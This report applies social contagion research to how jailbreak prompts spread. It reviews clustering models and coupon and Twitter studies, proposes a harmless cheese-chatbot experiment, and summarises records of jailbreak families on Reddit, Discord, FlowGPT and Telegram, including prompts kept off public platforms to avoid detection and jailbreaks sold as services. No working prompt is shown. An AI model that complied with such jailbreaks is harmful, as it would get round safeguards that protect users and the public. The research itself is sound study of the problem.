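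### How much weight the 22% can bear

The 22% figure is a share of combinations of two numbers, with every combination counted equally. It could be a poor guide to the share of real behaviours that clustering helps. Most people who come across a new behaviour online ignore it, so real values of *p1* may nearly all be small. Combinations in which *p1* is below 5% make up just under 10% of the space that Wan and colleagues searched. If most real behaviours fall in that strip, the share that clustering helps depends on how the regions divide the strip, and little can be inferred about that from the overall percentage.

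The paper's supplement also shows exceptions to the claim that random networks are always faster when both networks reach everyone. With eight contacts and permanent influence, a fully clustered ring was faster than a fully random network when *p1* was very small and *p2* was at least 0.5. These exceptions faded as *p1* rose, and none remained when *p1* was 10%.

A contagion is easily blocked on a ring, which makes the ring a hard test for clustering, and Region 1 was larger on a two-dimensional grid. Real networks also fall between fully clustered and fully random. Near the borders between regions, such as at *p1* = 0.1 and *p2* = 0.5, the behaviour spread further on a partly rewired ring than on a fully clustered or fully random network.

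Everyone in these simulations had the same number of contacts, and Wan and colleagues left real networks to future work. *Network localization governs social contagion dynamics with macro-level reinforcement* (2025) reports simulations on real networks of a different kind of contagion, in which wider adoption across the network adds to the influence of direct contacts. Contagions tended to spread more slowly and gain fewer adopters on networks where a weak contagion could start easily than on networks that suppressed weak contagions. This result also counts against the idea that stronger local ties always help, but it suggests that no one network is best at both starting and spreading a contagion.

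### What survives of the original claim

Simulations by Guilbeault and Centola add to the 2007 model's case for wide bridges. They measured the width of the bridge between two people's circles by counting the people in the second circle who belong to the first or have a tie to someone in it. A bridge is wide enough if that number reaches the adoption threshold. When thresholds were strict, rewiring ties at random reduced the share of bridges that were wide enough, and contagions reached the whole network less often. Wan and colleagues would expect the same result when *p1* is zero.

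Guilbeault and Centola then studied a real case of spread, the adoption of a microfinance programme in 43 Indian villages. They used estimated thresholds to calculate how far a contagion could travel from each household across wide bridges. Villages where these routes were longer on average had more households in the programme, with a correlation of 0.41. Longer average routes suggest wider reach here because the measure counts any pair of households that the contagion cannot connect as zero. The ordinary distance between households had a correlation of −0.27 with adoption, which was not statistically significant. With only 43 villages, both correlations are too imprecise to show that one measure predicts adoption better than the other.

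The household results are stronger. Neighbours of the households with the best wide-bridge routes were more likely to join than neighbours of the households that ranked highest on conventional measures, such as number of contacts. This difference remained after Guilbeault and Centola controlled for wealth and status, although households were not randomly assigned to their positions in the network.

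Eckles and colleagues used village data from the same research team, led by Abhijit Banerjee, and found that random ties would speed up a simulated contagion. This finding and Guilbeault and Centola's can both be true, because adding long ties may help a contagion overall while wide bridges still show which people in the existing network are best placed to start it. Wide bridges therefore remain useful for predicting where a behaviour will spread next.

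Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, accept that long ties can carry complex contagions but find that they mostly do so in one direction. Suppose the two groups of four friends from the start of this report are connected by three ties, linking Ben to Erik, Carla to Erik and Dev to Fay, and that everyone needs two adopting contacts before adopting. If all of Ana's group have adopted, Erik adopts because of Ben and Carla. Fay then adopts because of Dev and Erik, and Gus and Hana follow. But if Erik's group adopts first, Ben, Carla and Dev have only one adopting contact each, so nobody in Ana's group adopts. If the tie between Ben and Erik were replaced with one between Dev and Erik, adoption could spread in both directions.

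Tschofenig and Guilbeault simulated contagions from many starting points on artificial networks, school friendships and the Indian villages. Higher thresholds made the flow along ties more one-sided, and the longest ties were the most one-sided. On rewired rings, spread was greatest at a moderate level of randomness and collapsed when the network became almost fully random, because too few wide bridges were left.

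Tschofenig and Guilbeault also found that ties of medium strength, between people with some shared contacts but not too many, did the most to spread a complex contagion. A 2022 study of 20 million LinkedIn users had found the same pattern in how people got jobs, with moderately weak ties helping more than the weakest ones. The match is suggestive, but only if job tips are complex contagions, which Tschofenig and Guilbeault assume because applicants need to trust the source.

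If people respond to the share of their contacts who have adopted, which holds back those with many contacts, contagions tend to flow from small, tight groups at the edge of a network towards its centre. This reversal of the usual direction does not occur if people respond only to the number of adopters.

If people sometimes adopt after one contact, one-way bridges should occasionally carry adoption in the blocked direction. In the example, if each contact has a 10% chance of causing adoption, there is a 27% chance that at least one of Ben, Carla and Dev adopts at the first exposure. The other two would then have two adopting contacts. Tschofenig and Guilbeault report that flows stayed lopsided when they added occasional one-contact adoptions like those in the model of Eckles and colleagues. Their result therefore supports a narrower version of the original claim, in which long ties work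 but unevenly, and a network can have too many of them.

### From individuals to networks

A behaviour that people are more likely to adopt after hearing from several others doesn't always spread best in tight-knit groups. In one case that Wan and colleagues simulated, everyone had eight contacts, one exposure had a 10% chance of success, and reinforcement from a second contact made adoption certain. With those settings fixed, the effect of clustering depended on how long adopters stayed influential. When they were influential for a single step, the behaviour spread further on the clustered ring, and random rewiring reduced its reach. When they stayed influential for good, it reached everyone at any level of rewiring, and each increase in rewiring made it spread faster.

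An experiment can measure how people respond to repeated exposure, as Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) tried to do by exposing people to either one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a coupon. Clustering can help a jailbreak spread only if seeing it from more friends makes a person more likely to try it. But even if a second friend made people ten times as likely to try a jailbreak, it might not spread best through clustered communities. That also depends on how often one friend is enough, how many people each user reaches and how long the jailbreak stays in view.

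## How can complex contagion be told apart from other kinds of spread?

Researchers can recognise a complex contagion by comparing people with one contact who has adopted the behaviour to people with two. The comparison is reliable only when chance determines how many adopting contacts each person has, because many other processes can make people with more adopting contacts more likely to adopt.

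### The test for reinforcement

If one contact who has adopted has a chance *q* of leading a person to adopt, two such contacts acting independently have a chance of 1 − (1 − *q*)^2. A higher observed rate means that the contacts reinforce each other. When *q* is small, the predicted rate is only slightly below 2*q*, so the test is roughly whether two contacts have more than twice the effect of one.

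The test also has to allow for people who would adopt without any adopting contacts. Suppose 5% of people would try a jailbreak anyway, and each adopting contact adds an independent 5% chance. Then 9.75% of people with one adopting contact will try it, and 14.3% of people with two. A researcher who mistook the 9.75% for *q* would expect 18.5% after two contacts and could overlook real reinforcement. A good study therefore also needs a group with no adopting contacts.

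### A coupon for mobile data

Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, ran this test on a phone network of 48 million people, counting people as friends if they had called or texted each other during a three-month period. Some customers were encouraged to share a coupon for a mobile data product, and the number of encouraged friends each person had was random. The researchers measured whether that person redeemed a coupon within seven days. They analyzed about 2.5 million people, after excluding cases involving four voucher codes that customers had leaked to an online community. Unlike participants in Centola's 2010 experiment, people received no automatic message when a friend adopted, so they found out only if the friend told them or they noticed.

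Most encouraged friends never used the coupon. The average person in the study had 0.71 encouraged friends but only 0.08 who had redeemed a coupon first. Lee and colleagues estimated friends' influence from the differences that the random encouragement had created, because keen phone users tend to have keen friends, which would distort a direct comparison of people whose friends had and had not redeemed a coupon. For example, if encouragement makes 10% of friends redeem the coupon and raises adoption among their contacts by 0.1 percentage points, each friend who redeems it must raise a contact's chance of adopting by one percentage point. This reasoning assumes that encouragement affects a person's contacts only by making the friend adopt. A friend who mentioned the offer without using it would break the assumption and inflate the estimates.

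One active friend, meaning one who had redeemed the coupon, raised the chance of adoption within seven days by 0.010, or one percentage point. Two active friends raised it by 0.060. If the two exposures had acted independently, the increase would have been 1 − 0.99^2, or about 0.020, so the observed effect was three times what simple contagion would produce. The estimate for two friends is imprecise, partly because only 2.2% of the people tied to an encouraged customer had ties to two of them. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.036 to 0.084, but even the lower end is well above 0.020.

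Lee and colleagues measure the strength of reinforcement with α, which is 1 when exposures are independent and higher when they reinforce each other. At rates this low, α is close to the observed effect of two friends divided by the effect expected if exposures were independent. It was 3.08 over seven days and between 2.3 and 2.6 over periods of six hours to two days. In a stricter check, which measured the effect of encouraged friends whether or not they had adopted, α fell to about 1.6 over seven days. The evidence that reinforcement exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

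These figures place the coupon roughly on Wan and colleagues' map of *p1* and *p2*. If *p1* is 0.010 and two adopters together have a 0.060 chance of success, *p2* is about 0.051. That is about five times *p1*, above the minimum ratio of about two for clustering to help. But both chances are low, and people in the study had about 65 contacts on average. If adopters influence that many contacts for one week, the critical value of *p1* is about 0.016, so the coupon would die out on a random network and could spread only with clustering, if at all. If they influence their contacts at the same rate for a second week, the critical value falls to about 0.008, and the coupon could spread even on a random network.

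This placement is only approximate, because a seven-day rate is not a chance per step. A friend might have brought up the coupon once that week or ten times, and the study did not measure how long a friend's influence lasted. Still, the coupon shows that a real product can combine a low *p1* with strong reinforcement, the conditions under which clustering is most likely to help spread.

Friends who had more contacts in common with a person also had more influence on them. Lee and colleagues concluded that people with many shared contacts have closer relationships, which carry more influence. The coupon could also have reached the person through a shared contact, but they found this effect far too weak to explain the difference. An encouraged customer and a friend had about 2.8 contacts in common on average. If each step has a 1% chance of success, the indirect routes together have about a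 0.03% chance, compared with 1% for the direct tie. Shared contacts were not assigned at random, so other differences between close and distant friends could also be responsible. If Lee and colleagues are right, though, the case for clustering is stronger, because ties inside a cluster would have a higher *p1* and *p2* than long ties, whereas Wan and colleagues gave every tie the same values.

### Exposure curves on Twitter

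An exposure curve shows how likely people who have not yet adopted are to do so directly after their first exposure, their second, their third and so on. The curve is flat in a simple contagion, and reinforcement makes it rise. It often falls after more exposures, which can happen even if reinforcement continues. The people who are easiest to persuade adopt early, so those who remain after ten exposures are mostly people who will never adopt.

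In *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics*, Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg (2011) plotted the probability that a Twitter user would adopt a hashtag against the number of exposures to it. They studied the 500 most widely used hashtags in more than three billion messages. Each exposure was a different person who had used the hashtag and whom the user had mentioned by name in at least three messages. On average, the probability peaked at around 2% after two to four exposures and then declined. Repeated exposures kept more of their effect for hashtags on controversial political topics than for conversational ones such as #cantlivewithout, where the effect faded quickly. The researchers presented the political result as the first large-scale confirmation of complex contagion.

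Their measure, persistence, does not quite support that reading. It is the area under the curve divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that could contain the curve. A flat curve nearly fills its rectangle, so a perfectly simple contagion would score close to 1, higher than any of the categories they studied. The rise at the start of the curve is better evidence for reinforcement. Hashtags about sport were also unusually persistent, even though naming a football team is not very controversial.

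Romero and colleagues also looked at the first 500 users of each hashtag. Among these users, political hashtags had an average of 935 triangles (sets of three people who were all connected), compared with 384 for hashtags in general. This fits a behaviour that spreads through clusters, but people who care about the same political cause would talk to each other even if none of them had persuaded another to use the hashtag. The researchers said they used the curves for prediction and not necessarily to infer causes.

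*Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing causes by running an experiment with 39 Twitter bots. The bots passed for people in the San Francisco area and together attracted about 25,000 followers. In late 2014 they introduced eight hashtags, including one that encouraged flu vaccination and one that invited people to high-five a stranger. Because the hashtags were new and many users followed several bots, the researchers could compare the effect of seeing a hashtag from several sources with the effect of seeing it repeatedly.

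The researchers fitted two models to the retweets. In one, every exposure had the same chance of leading to a retweet, whichever bot it came from. In the other, only the number of different bots mattered, and the chance rose steeply around a threshold. They could not tell which tweets a user had actually seen, so they tried a wide range of values for the chance of seeing one. The model based on the number of different bots fitted better at every value they tried, even after a penalty for its greater complexity.

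The two models that Mønsted and colleagues compared differ both in what they count and in the shape of the response, so either difference could explain why one fits better. The number of bots a person followed was also not random. All the bots tried to attract anyone who had followed one of them, so the people who followed five were presumably those who follow accounts most readily, and they may retweet more readily too. The bots also retweeted one another, so someone who followed only one could see posts from several. The experiment therefore removed the problem of outside exposure to the hashtags, but it only partly solved the problem that people who receive many exposures may differ from those who receive few.

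### What looks like reinforcement

People with two contacts who have adopted a behavior differ from people with one such contact in other ways too. Friends are often alike, a tendency that sociologists call homophily. Someone with two friends who jailbreak chatbots is probably more interested in chatbots than someone with one, and might have tried a jailbreak without either friend's influence. Researchers can adjust only for the interests they have measured. Shalizi and Thomas showed in 2011 that when an unmeasured trait both draws people together and affects what they do, researchers cannot separate its effect from contagion using observational data alone. According to *Beyond Contagion*, they argued that researchers can get around this only with assumptions from outside the data.

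A shared outside source has a similar effect. Three friends might learn about a jailbreak from the same popular video on the same evening. If one of them posts about it a day after the other two, a researcher who sees only the forum will record that friend as having adopted it after two exposures.

Independent invention is a particular problem with jailbreaks, because people who want the same forbidden answer from the same model are likely to try similar things. Two users may arrive at the same general technique without having read each other's posts. Exact wording is good evidence of copying, since users who share the same 300 words, including a spelling mistake, have almost certainly copied from somewhere. But people also edit what they copy. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (Hébert-Dufresne, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), a review of how contagions affect one another, notes that researchers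 can follow a changing contagion by tracking short phrases that are unlikely to change.

Pooling data from different communities can also create the appearance of reinforcement, because things spread more readily in some communities than in others. Suppose each exposure to an adopter has a 2% chance of leading to adoption in a strict forum and a 20% chance in a lax one, regardless of earlier exposures. Adopters accumulate in the lax forum, so people who have seen two adopters are more likely to be there than people who have seen one. If the lax forum accounts for a tenth of those who have seen one adopter and half of those who have seen two, the pooled adoption rates are 3.8% after one exposure and 20% after two. Two independent exposures at the 3.8% rate would lead to only 7.5% adoption, so a researcher could mistake the difference between the forums for strong reinforcement.

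St-Onge, Hébert-Dufresne and Allard (2023), in *Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings*, showed that this mistake is systematic. When they simulated simple contagions on real networks of groups and then ignored the differences between groups, their estimates were biased towards complex contagion. They give moderation practices in social media communities as an example of such a difference. The bias appears early in an outbreak, when researchers studying a new jailbreak would collect much of their data.

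Two contagions that help each other spread can also look like reinforcement. Suppose a complaint about over-cautious chatbots is spreading through a forum at the same time as a jailbreak, and people who accept the complaint are more willing to try the jailbreak. Someone who has seen two adopters of the jailbreak has probably also seen the complaint more often than someone who has seen one. The jailbreak would then seem to need several contacts, even though both contagions could be simple.

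Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young (*Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement*, 2019) proved that in a population where everyone mixes with everyone else, the equations for one of two interacting contagions can take exactly the same form as those for a complex contagion. They also simulated spread among 10,000 people, each belonging to a tight group of 12 and having nine random contacts outside it. Measures such as how many of a person's contacts had adopted when that person did distinguished simple contagions from the other two kinds, but not interacting contagions from complex ones. They concluded that measuring social reinforcement is "practically impossible".

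That conclusion is too strong for experiments. If researchers randomly assign how many adopting contacts people have, those with one and those with two will on average have heard the same complaints and rumours beforehand. Randomisation cannot remove a second contagion that arrives with the first, as when a friend who shares a coupon also talks about how useful mobile internet is. But that talk is part of the friend's influence, and for many purposes the estimate should include it.

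Feeds can also make simple contagion look complex. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) notes that each additional active contact makes a person more likely to come across the content. If each post has an independent chance of being visible, the test still works, because the chance of seeing a post and the chance of acting on it combine into a single *q*. The test fails if a second adopter makes the first one's post more visible. For example, a feed might show a post to 20% of people with one friend who has shared it and to 60% of people with two. If 10% of those who see it adopt, the adoption rates are 2% and 6%, and the difference comes entirely from how many people saw the post.

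### When the data give different answers

In *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell from the details of each adoption whether it was simple, complex or spontaneous (not caused by any contact). In simulations, where the right answer was known, their methods were right about 90% of the time in the easiest setting and about 70% when the strengths of influence were unknown. They were least accurate when a single contact was usually enough, because a person then adopts straight after the first exposure whether the contagion is simple or complex.

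The same methods gave sharply conflicting results on real data. Andres and colleagues applied two of them to 6,274 cases in which French Twitter users adopted yellow vest protest hashtags.

| Method | Simple | Complex | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (combines many decision trees) | 970 | 349 | 4,955 |
| Likelihood (picks the mechanism that best explains the timing) | 4,440 | 1,447 | 387 |

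Nobody knows which process led each of these users to adopt, so the data cannot show which method was more accurate. Andres and colleagues suspected that delays in posting were to blame. A user may be convinced by the first tweet but see four more before posting two days later, so the record suggests that it took five. When they retrained the random forest on simulations that included such delays, it classified most of the adoptions as simple. Someone who tries a jailbreak in private and mentions it weeks later would leave the same misleading record.

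Another method uses the order in which people adopt. A simple contagion tends to reach well-connected people early, since they have the most chances to catch it. But if people respond to the share of their contacts who have adopted, well-connected people adopt late. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) uses such patterns to classify a contagion from a single instance of its spread. The method requires data on who is connected to whom, which is hard to get on a forum where people mostly read without replying.

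The total number of adopters over time is much easier to obtain, but it is even less useful for detecting reinforcement. A reinforced contagion may not visibly outpace exponential growth, even though more people have several adopting contacts as it spreads. In their supplement, Lee and colleagues simulated contagions on a random network where everyone had 20 contacts and each early adopter won over 1.2 others on average. Without reinforcement, the number of adopters grew exponentially, by a constant percentage per day. With reinforcement at α = 1.2, the curve looked much the same. On a random network, reinforcement has little effect while adopters are rare, and once they are common the contagion is spreading fast anyway. Growth visibly outpaced the exponential only when α reached 2.

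Their estimate for the coupon was above 2, so reinforcement that strong might show up in a growth curve. It would appear sooner in a clustered network, where people have two adopting contacts from early on. But faster-than-exponential growth would not prove reinforcement, because interacting contagions can also produce it. Weekly counts of a jailbreak's appearances online can neither prove nor rule out reinforcement.

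### A study of jailbreaks

An experiment on jailbreaks could combine the random exposures of the coupon study with the traceable messages of the bot study. Researchers could build a practice chatbot that refuses to discuss something harmless, such as cheese, and write a prompt that gets around the refusal. Adult volunteers would join a forum made for the study, where other members would post the prompt. Each member's copy would differ in an irrelevant detail, such as a name, so the researchers could see whose copy a volunteer had used.

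The researchers would randomly assign each volunteer to see no post, one post, two posts by the same member, or two posts by different members. They would measure whether volunteers enter the prompt into the chatbot within a week, which avoids the delay between using a jailbreak and talking about it. They would also record whether volunteers opened the posts. If one post leads 10% of people to try the prompt, the possible explanations predict different results.

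| Explanation | No post | One post | Two posts, same member | Two posts, different members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple contagion | 0% | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| Complex contagion | 0% | 10% | 19% or less | Well above 19% |
| Repetition draws attention | 0% | 10% | Well above 19% | Well above 19% |
| Outside source or independent invention | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The researchers need two posts by the same member to tell reinforcement from repetition. The exact wording would help explain any adoptions among people who saw no post. A marked copy would mean somebody had passed it to them, while different wording would mean they had probably invented their own.

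The study would have to be large. If 2% of people try the prompt after one post, about 4% should try it after two if each exposure acts independently. If the true rate after two posts is 6%, the researchers would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than took part in Centola's whole experiment. They could also vary the cost of a failed attempt, for example by deducting part of the volunteer's payment. If reinforcement appeared only when failure cost money, jailbreaks that anyone can test for free should spread as simple contagions.

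To test whether clustering helps the prompt spread, the researchers would also have to place volunteers in clustered and random networks and let the prompt pass from person to person. Centola placed volunteers this way in six pairs of networks, but the researchers would need many more pairs.

Chat logs could show what people do outside an experiment. Volunteers could share timestamped records of the prompts they enter and the forum posts they view, and researchers could find when each person first used a prompt from a known family. The most useful comparison would be between people who visited a thread shortly before a second member endorsed a prompt and people who visited shortly after. Both groups chose the same thread on the same day, so they should have similar interests, and chance would largely determine who saw the second endorsement. Simple contagion would be favoured if the later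 visitors were no more likely to use the prompt than they would be if each exposure acted independently. If many people used a prompt before viewing any post that contained it, an outside source would be the better explanation. The records would still miss some exposures, because people also learn about jailbreaks from private messages and on devices that the study does not cover.

Neither study should put a working jailbreak in front of people who did not already have it. The Twitter bots deceived thousands of users who had never agreed to take part. An ethics board at Indiana University approved that study, whose hashtags promoted things like vaccination and exercise, but the same deception would be much harder to defend if the bots taught people to get around safeguards. Chat logs contain private conversations and could reveal who is behind a pseudonymous account, so researchers could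 search for matches on the volunteer's own device and collect only the time and prompt family of each match. They should also report any jailbreak that still works to the developer.

These limits make experiments less informative about real jailbreaks. Persuading a chatbot to talk about cheese carries no risk of a ban or a friend's disapproval. If people want company mainly when they do something risky, a harmless experiment will show less reinforcement than occurs among people who use real jailbreaks.

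## How have jailbreak prompts spread so far?

Most families of jailbreak prompts in the public record came from one or two accounts and disappeared within weeks, while a few kept circulating for most of a year. Either simple or complex contagion could have produced this pattern. The record consists of posts, and nobody knows how many people read each post or tried its prompt, so we can't tell from it whether people needed to see a jailbreak from several others before using it.

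Shen and colleagues compiled the fullest record for *Do Anything Now*, covering December 2022 to December 2023. This was an early period, when about 90% of the jailbreaks on the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT targeted GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

### Collecting the prompts

Shen and colleagues gathered prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit boards, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two ready-made datasets. They chose the Reddit boards by how many posts mentioned ChatGPT. To find Discord servers, they searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", looked through the 20 results with the most members, and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts.

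The researchers mostly relied on users to label jailbreaks. They counted a prompt from Reddit's general ChatGPT boards, Discord or FlowGPT as a jailbreak if its poster had tagged it as one, and they counted every prompt from r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Software extracted the prompts using each community's standard post format, and two of the researchers checked the results. Of the 15,140 prompts they collected, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

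This method would miss a jailbreak that someone pasted into a Reddit comment, posted without a tag or sent in a private message. But it seems to keep repeated copies, which are the most valuable part of the data for a study of spread. The counts for the 14 sources add up to exactly 1,405, so Shen and colleagues apparently did not merge copies of a prompt that appeared in more than one source.

### 131 families of texts

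To find related prompts, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They converted this distance into a similarity score and linked two prompts if the score was above 0.5. An algorithm then found 131 groups whose prompts had many links to each other and few to prompts outside the group.

Shen and colleagues call these groups of similar prompts "jailbreak communities", because network scientists use "community" for any densely linked group. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites the finding as "131 jailbreak communities over platforms such as Reddit and Discord", which sounds like 131 groups of users. But strangers who copy the same post can produce prompts in the same group, and close friends can write prompts that fall into different ones. We therefore can't tell from the 131 groups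 whether the people who shared jailbreaks knew each other, which is what clustering means in Centola's theory.

The families are still useful for tracing copied prompts, but much less useful for tracing how the skill of writing them spreads. If someone learns how a prompt works and writes a new version in different words, that version will appear in the data as the start of a new family or as part of no family.

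### Who posted them

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 (79%) did so only once. Another 28 accounts (3.5%) kept posting for more than 100 days. They averaged nine jailbreaks each and supplied roughly 250 of the 1,405 jailbreaks. The busiest was a Discord account that posted 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days and quickly moved on to newer models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard, as they came out.

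The one-time sharers are consistent with both simple and complex contagion. Someone might find a prompt, pass it on and lose interest, or might join in only after seeing several others post and still post just once. Some may have written the prompt they shared, without being influenced by anyone else.

Data on the busiest accounts could help show whether jailbreak prompts spread by simple or complex contagion. In a simple contagion, one person who posts a prompt on three servers can start it spreading on each of them. In a complex contagion, the prompt would also need other backers on every server, because one person counts as a single source however often they post. Shen and colleagues do not report how often other members took up the prompts these accounts posted.

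At most 35 of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks posted them in more than one source, since the counts for the separate sources add up to 838. If those accounts were the only links between communities, a contagion that needs wide bridges should have had trouble crossing. But many people use different names on different platforms, and thousands may read two boards without posting on either, so the bridges could be much wider than these counts show.

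### Small families and large ones

About 91% of the jailbreak prompt families contained fewer than nine prompts. These small families reached an average of two sources and involved two accounts over 42 days, while the larger ones averaged seve​n sources and 24 accounts over 208 days. Even the two most widely shared families involved only about 40 accounts each.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the large families contained the most effective prompts, because users pass on prompts that work and write variants of them. This is plausible, but chance alone can produce a few large families among many small ones, even in a simple contagion where every prompt is equally appealing. Suppose each person who posts a prompt leads an average of 0.8 others to post it, with the number following a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events). About 45% of prompts then never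 get a second poster, 86% end with fewer than nine posters, and about 4% reach 24 or more.

A complex contagion would look similar. A prompt would spread widely only where several posters happened to reach the same readers, and would stop spreading wherever too few people had posted it to persuade the next person.

The small families count against the strictest version of complex contagion, in which nobody ever acts on one person's example. If a family has only two posters, the second can have seen at most one earlier poster. The strict version could still hold if the second poster had also read comments from people who had tried the prompt, since the counts leave out comments, or if both accounts belong to one person who used different names on Reddit and Discord. Small families are consistent with the looser definition, in which a single contact is sometimes enough.

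The gap between 42 and 208 days is partly due to the number of posts in each family. Shen and colleagues measured a family's life from its first post to its last, and that span tends to be longer when there are more posts. If posts fell at random within the same 226 days, the first and last would be about 75 days apart on average in a family of two posts, and about 208 days apart in a family of 24. The small families' average of 42 days is well below 75, so they probably did die out sooner, but by less than the raw difference.

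### From one platform to the next

Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord. The earliest large family, made up of the original "Do Anything Now" prompt and its close variants, started on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023. On 9 February, variants began to appear on other Reddit boards and Discord channels. Jailbreaks usually reached websites last, an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

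A prompt that stayed in one community for a month and then appeared in several others could have spread by complex contagion, needing to build up support in the first community before it could cross to the others. But simple contagions also start slowly, because few people have anything to pass on at first, and a news story or popular video could have taken the prompt to several communities at once.

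The 23-day lag is even less informative, because a prompt counts as having reached a website after a single upload. The uploader may be a collector who doesn't care whether anyone else uses it. Later posts on the site would be better evidence. If they multiplied only after two or three accounts there had shared the prompt, reinforcement would be a more likely explanation. Shen and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could look for this pattern, but they would have few accounts to study. Even a large family, with 24 accounts spread over seven sources, averaged only three or four per source.

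Prompt families that began on Discord took longer to reach other platforms. One, which Shen and colleagues named "Anarchy", took 109 days to spread from Discord to a website and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, the researchers found members explicitly asking each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, where developers might detect them.

The delay resembles what Centola and Macy would expect when long ties cannot carry a contagion. But members could easily have shared the prompts outside the server and were asked not to. A request for secrecy makes each member less likely to tell an outsider, which would slow a simple contagion too. The request does suggest that the server was a real social group whose members expected to have some influence over each other. The last recorded post in this family of prompts came 17 days after the family reached Reddit. Publicity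 may have led to a patch, as the members feared, or users may just have moved on.

In late 2023 much of the sharing moved to websites. Reddit and Discord had supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks up to August, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. Some of this change comes from when the sources started and stopped. Of the three websites, JailbreakChat stopped updating after May and the prompts from AIPRM end in June, so all the later website prompts come from FlowGPT. Three of the six Discord servers supplied no prompts after September, and the Reddit data stop at the end of November.

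Two of the large jailbreak families, however, appeared only on FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues also noticed users packaging a jailbreak with a model as a ready-made service and using forums more to advertise it. Anyone who finds such a package through FlowGPT's search box has had no contact with an earlier user, so neither simple nor complex contagion describes how they found it.

### Posts, readers and users

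In Shen and colleagues' data, 183 of r/ChatGPTJailbreak's roughly 13,500 members posted a jailbreak, as did 147 of r/ChatGPT's 2.3 million. These counts don't measure how many other members read or used the prompts.

The data don't show how many people saw a prompt from one person, how many saw it from several, or how many in each group went on to use it. Researchers would need these numbers to estimate *p1* and *p2*, the chances of adoption below and above the reinforcement threshold.

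Counts of posts are also a poor measure of how many people use a prompt. Someone who finds a working jailbreak on a forum has little reason to post it there again, but might well post it to a forum that lacks it. Post counts therefore probably understate how far a jailbreak spreads within a community, relative to how often it crosses between communities. This makes the theory harder to test, because a complex contagion should spread mostly within communities.

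### The record since 2023

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) monitored English-language public forums from January to May 2025. Its software picked out 352 candidate prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums. Discarding files that could not be processed and merging prompts with nearly the same meaning left 198. The table compares their sources with those of the 1,405 jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023.

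| Platform | December 2022 to December 2023 | January to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 469 | 85 |
| Reddit | 425 | 62 |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 509 | Not monitored |
| GitHub | Not searched directly | 36 |
| Security forums | Not searched | 15 |
| X | Not searched directly | None in the final set |
| Ready-made datasets | 2 | Not used |
| 4chan and Telegram | Not searched | Not monitored |

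Discord was slightly ahead of Reddit in both periods. The studies used such different filters that the comparison shows little else, and the later study cannot show whether the move to websites lasted. The later study also merged prompts by meaning, whereas Shen and colleagues grouped them by wording. Merging by meaning catches reworded copies, but it can also combine prompts that people invented separately.

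Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord as the place where people devise and refine jailbreaks before these move to slower platforms. They may be right, but their data are a snapshot. Their diagram of a jailbreak passing from forums to GitHub, then to Discord and Twitter, and finally to Reddit is hypothetical, and they leave tracking real ones to future work. They designed their system to distinguish cross-posted prompts from independent discoveries and to identify users who link communities. If it does so, it will fill some gaps in the earlier record, though it will still record only posts, not the use of the prompts.

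Many of the prompts people shared in 2025 may have been useless to their readers. Gasmi and colleagues tested 71 altered versions of each prompt on nine commercial models, and only 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content. Prompts from Discord succeeded most often, at 2.8%, and those from GitHub least often, at 1.3%. Some of the alterations could have broken a working prompt, so the originals may have succeeded more often.

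More recent research by the monitoring company Open Measures centres on 4chan and Telegram, which neither earlier study covered. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports that Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the Open Measures study, found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They also promote them on X, often with links to Discord, although Aliapoulios called this part "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

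If this map is right, the route may involve more than one kind of contagion. A customer on Telegram responds to an advert and a price, and may never learn whether anyone else has bought the product. Members of a Discord server who work on a prompt together can see who else is involved, so social reinforcement is more likely there.

Other research supports parts of the map. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026) describes jailbreaks for two Claude models offered on a Telegram channel, although the security company does not vouch that they worked. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied communities that make sexual images of real people without their consent. On 4chan, people who made such images or taught others to make them discussed jailbroken general-purpose models and downloadable models. On Reddit, most of the activity came from promoters of commercial tools.

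GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found sovereign citizens, who reject the authority of the state, sharing prompts and links to chatbot conversations on Telegram and X. They worked together to get the answers they wanted and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Social reinforcement is more likely among them than among a seller's customers because they share a cause.

*In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* (Open Measures, 2026) argues that online threats often develop for months in fringe communities before they reach major platforms. Open Measures sells monitoring of fringe platforms, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it gives a relevant example. Since October 2025, users of a small imageboard called Soyjak.party have built AI tools for doxing, which means finding and publishing someone's private information. In September 2026 the practice was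 still largely confined to that site, although the tools had begun to spread. People elsewhere may have needed more encouragement than a few outsiders could give them, as in a complex contagion, or few of them may have wanted to dox anyone.

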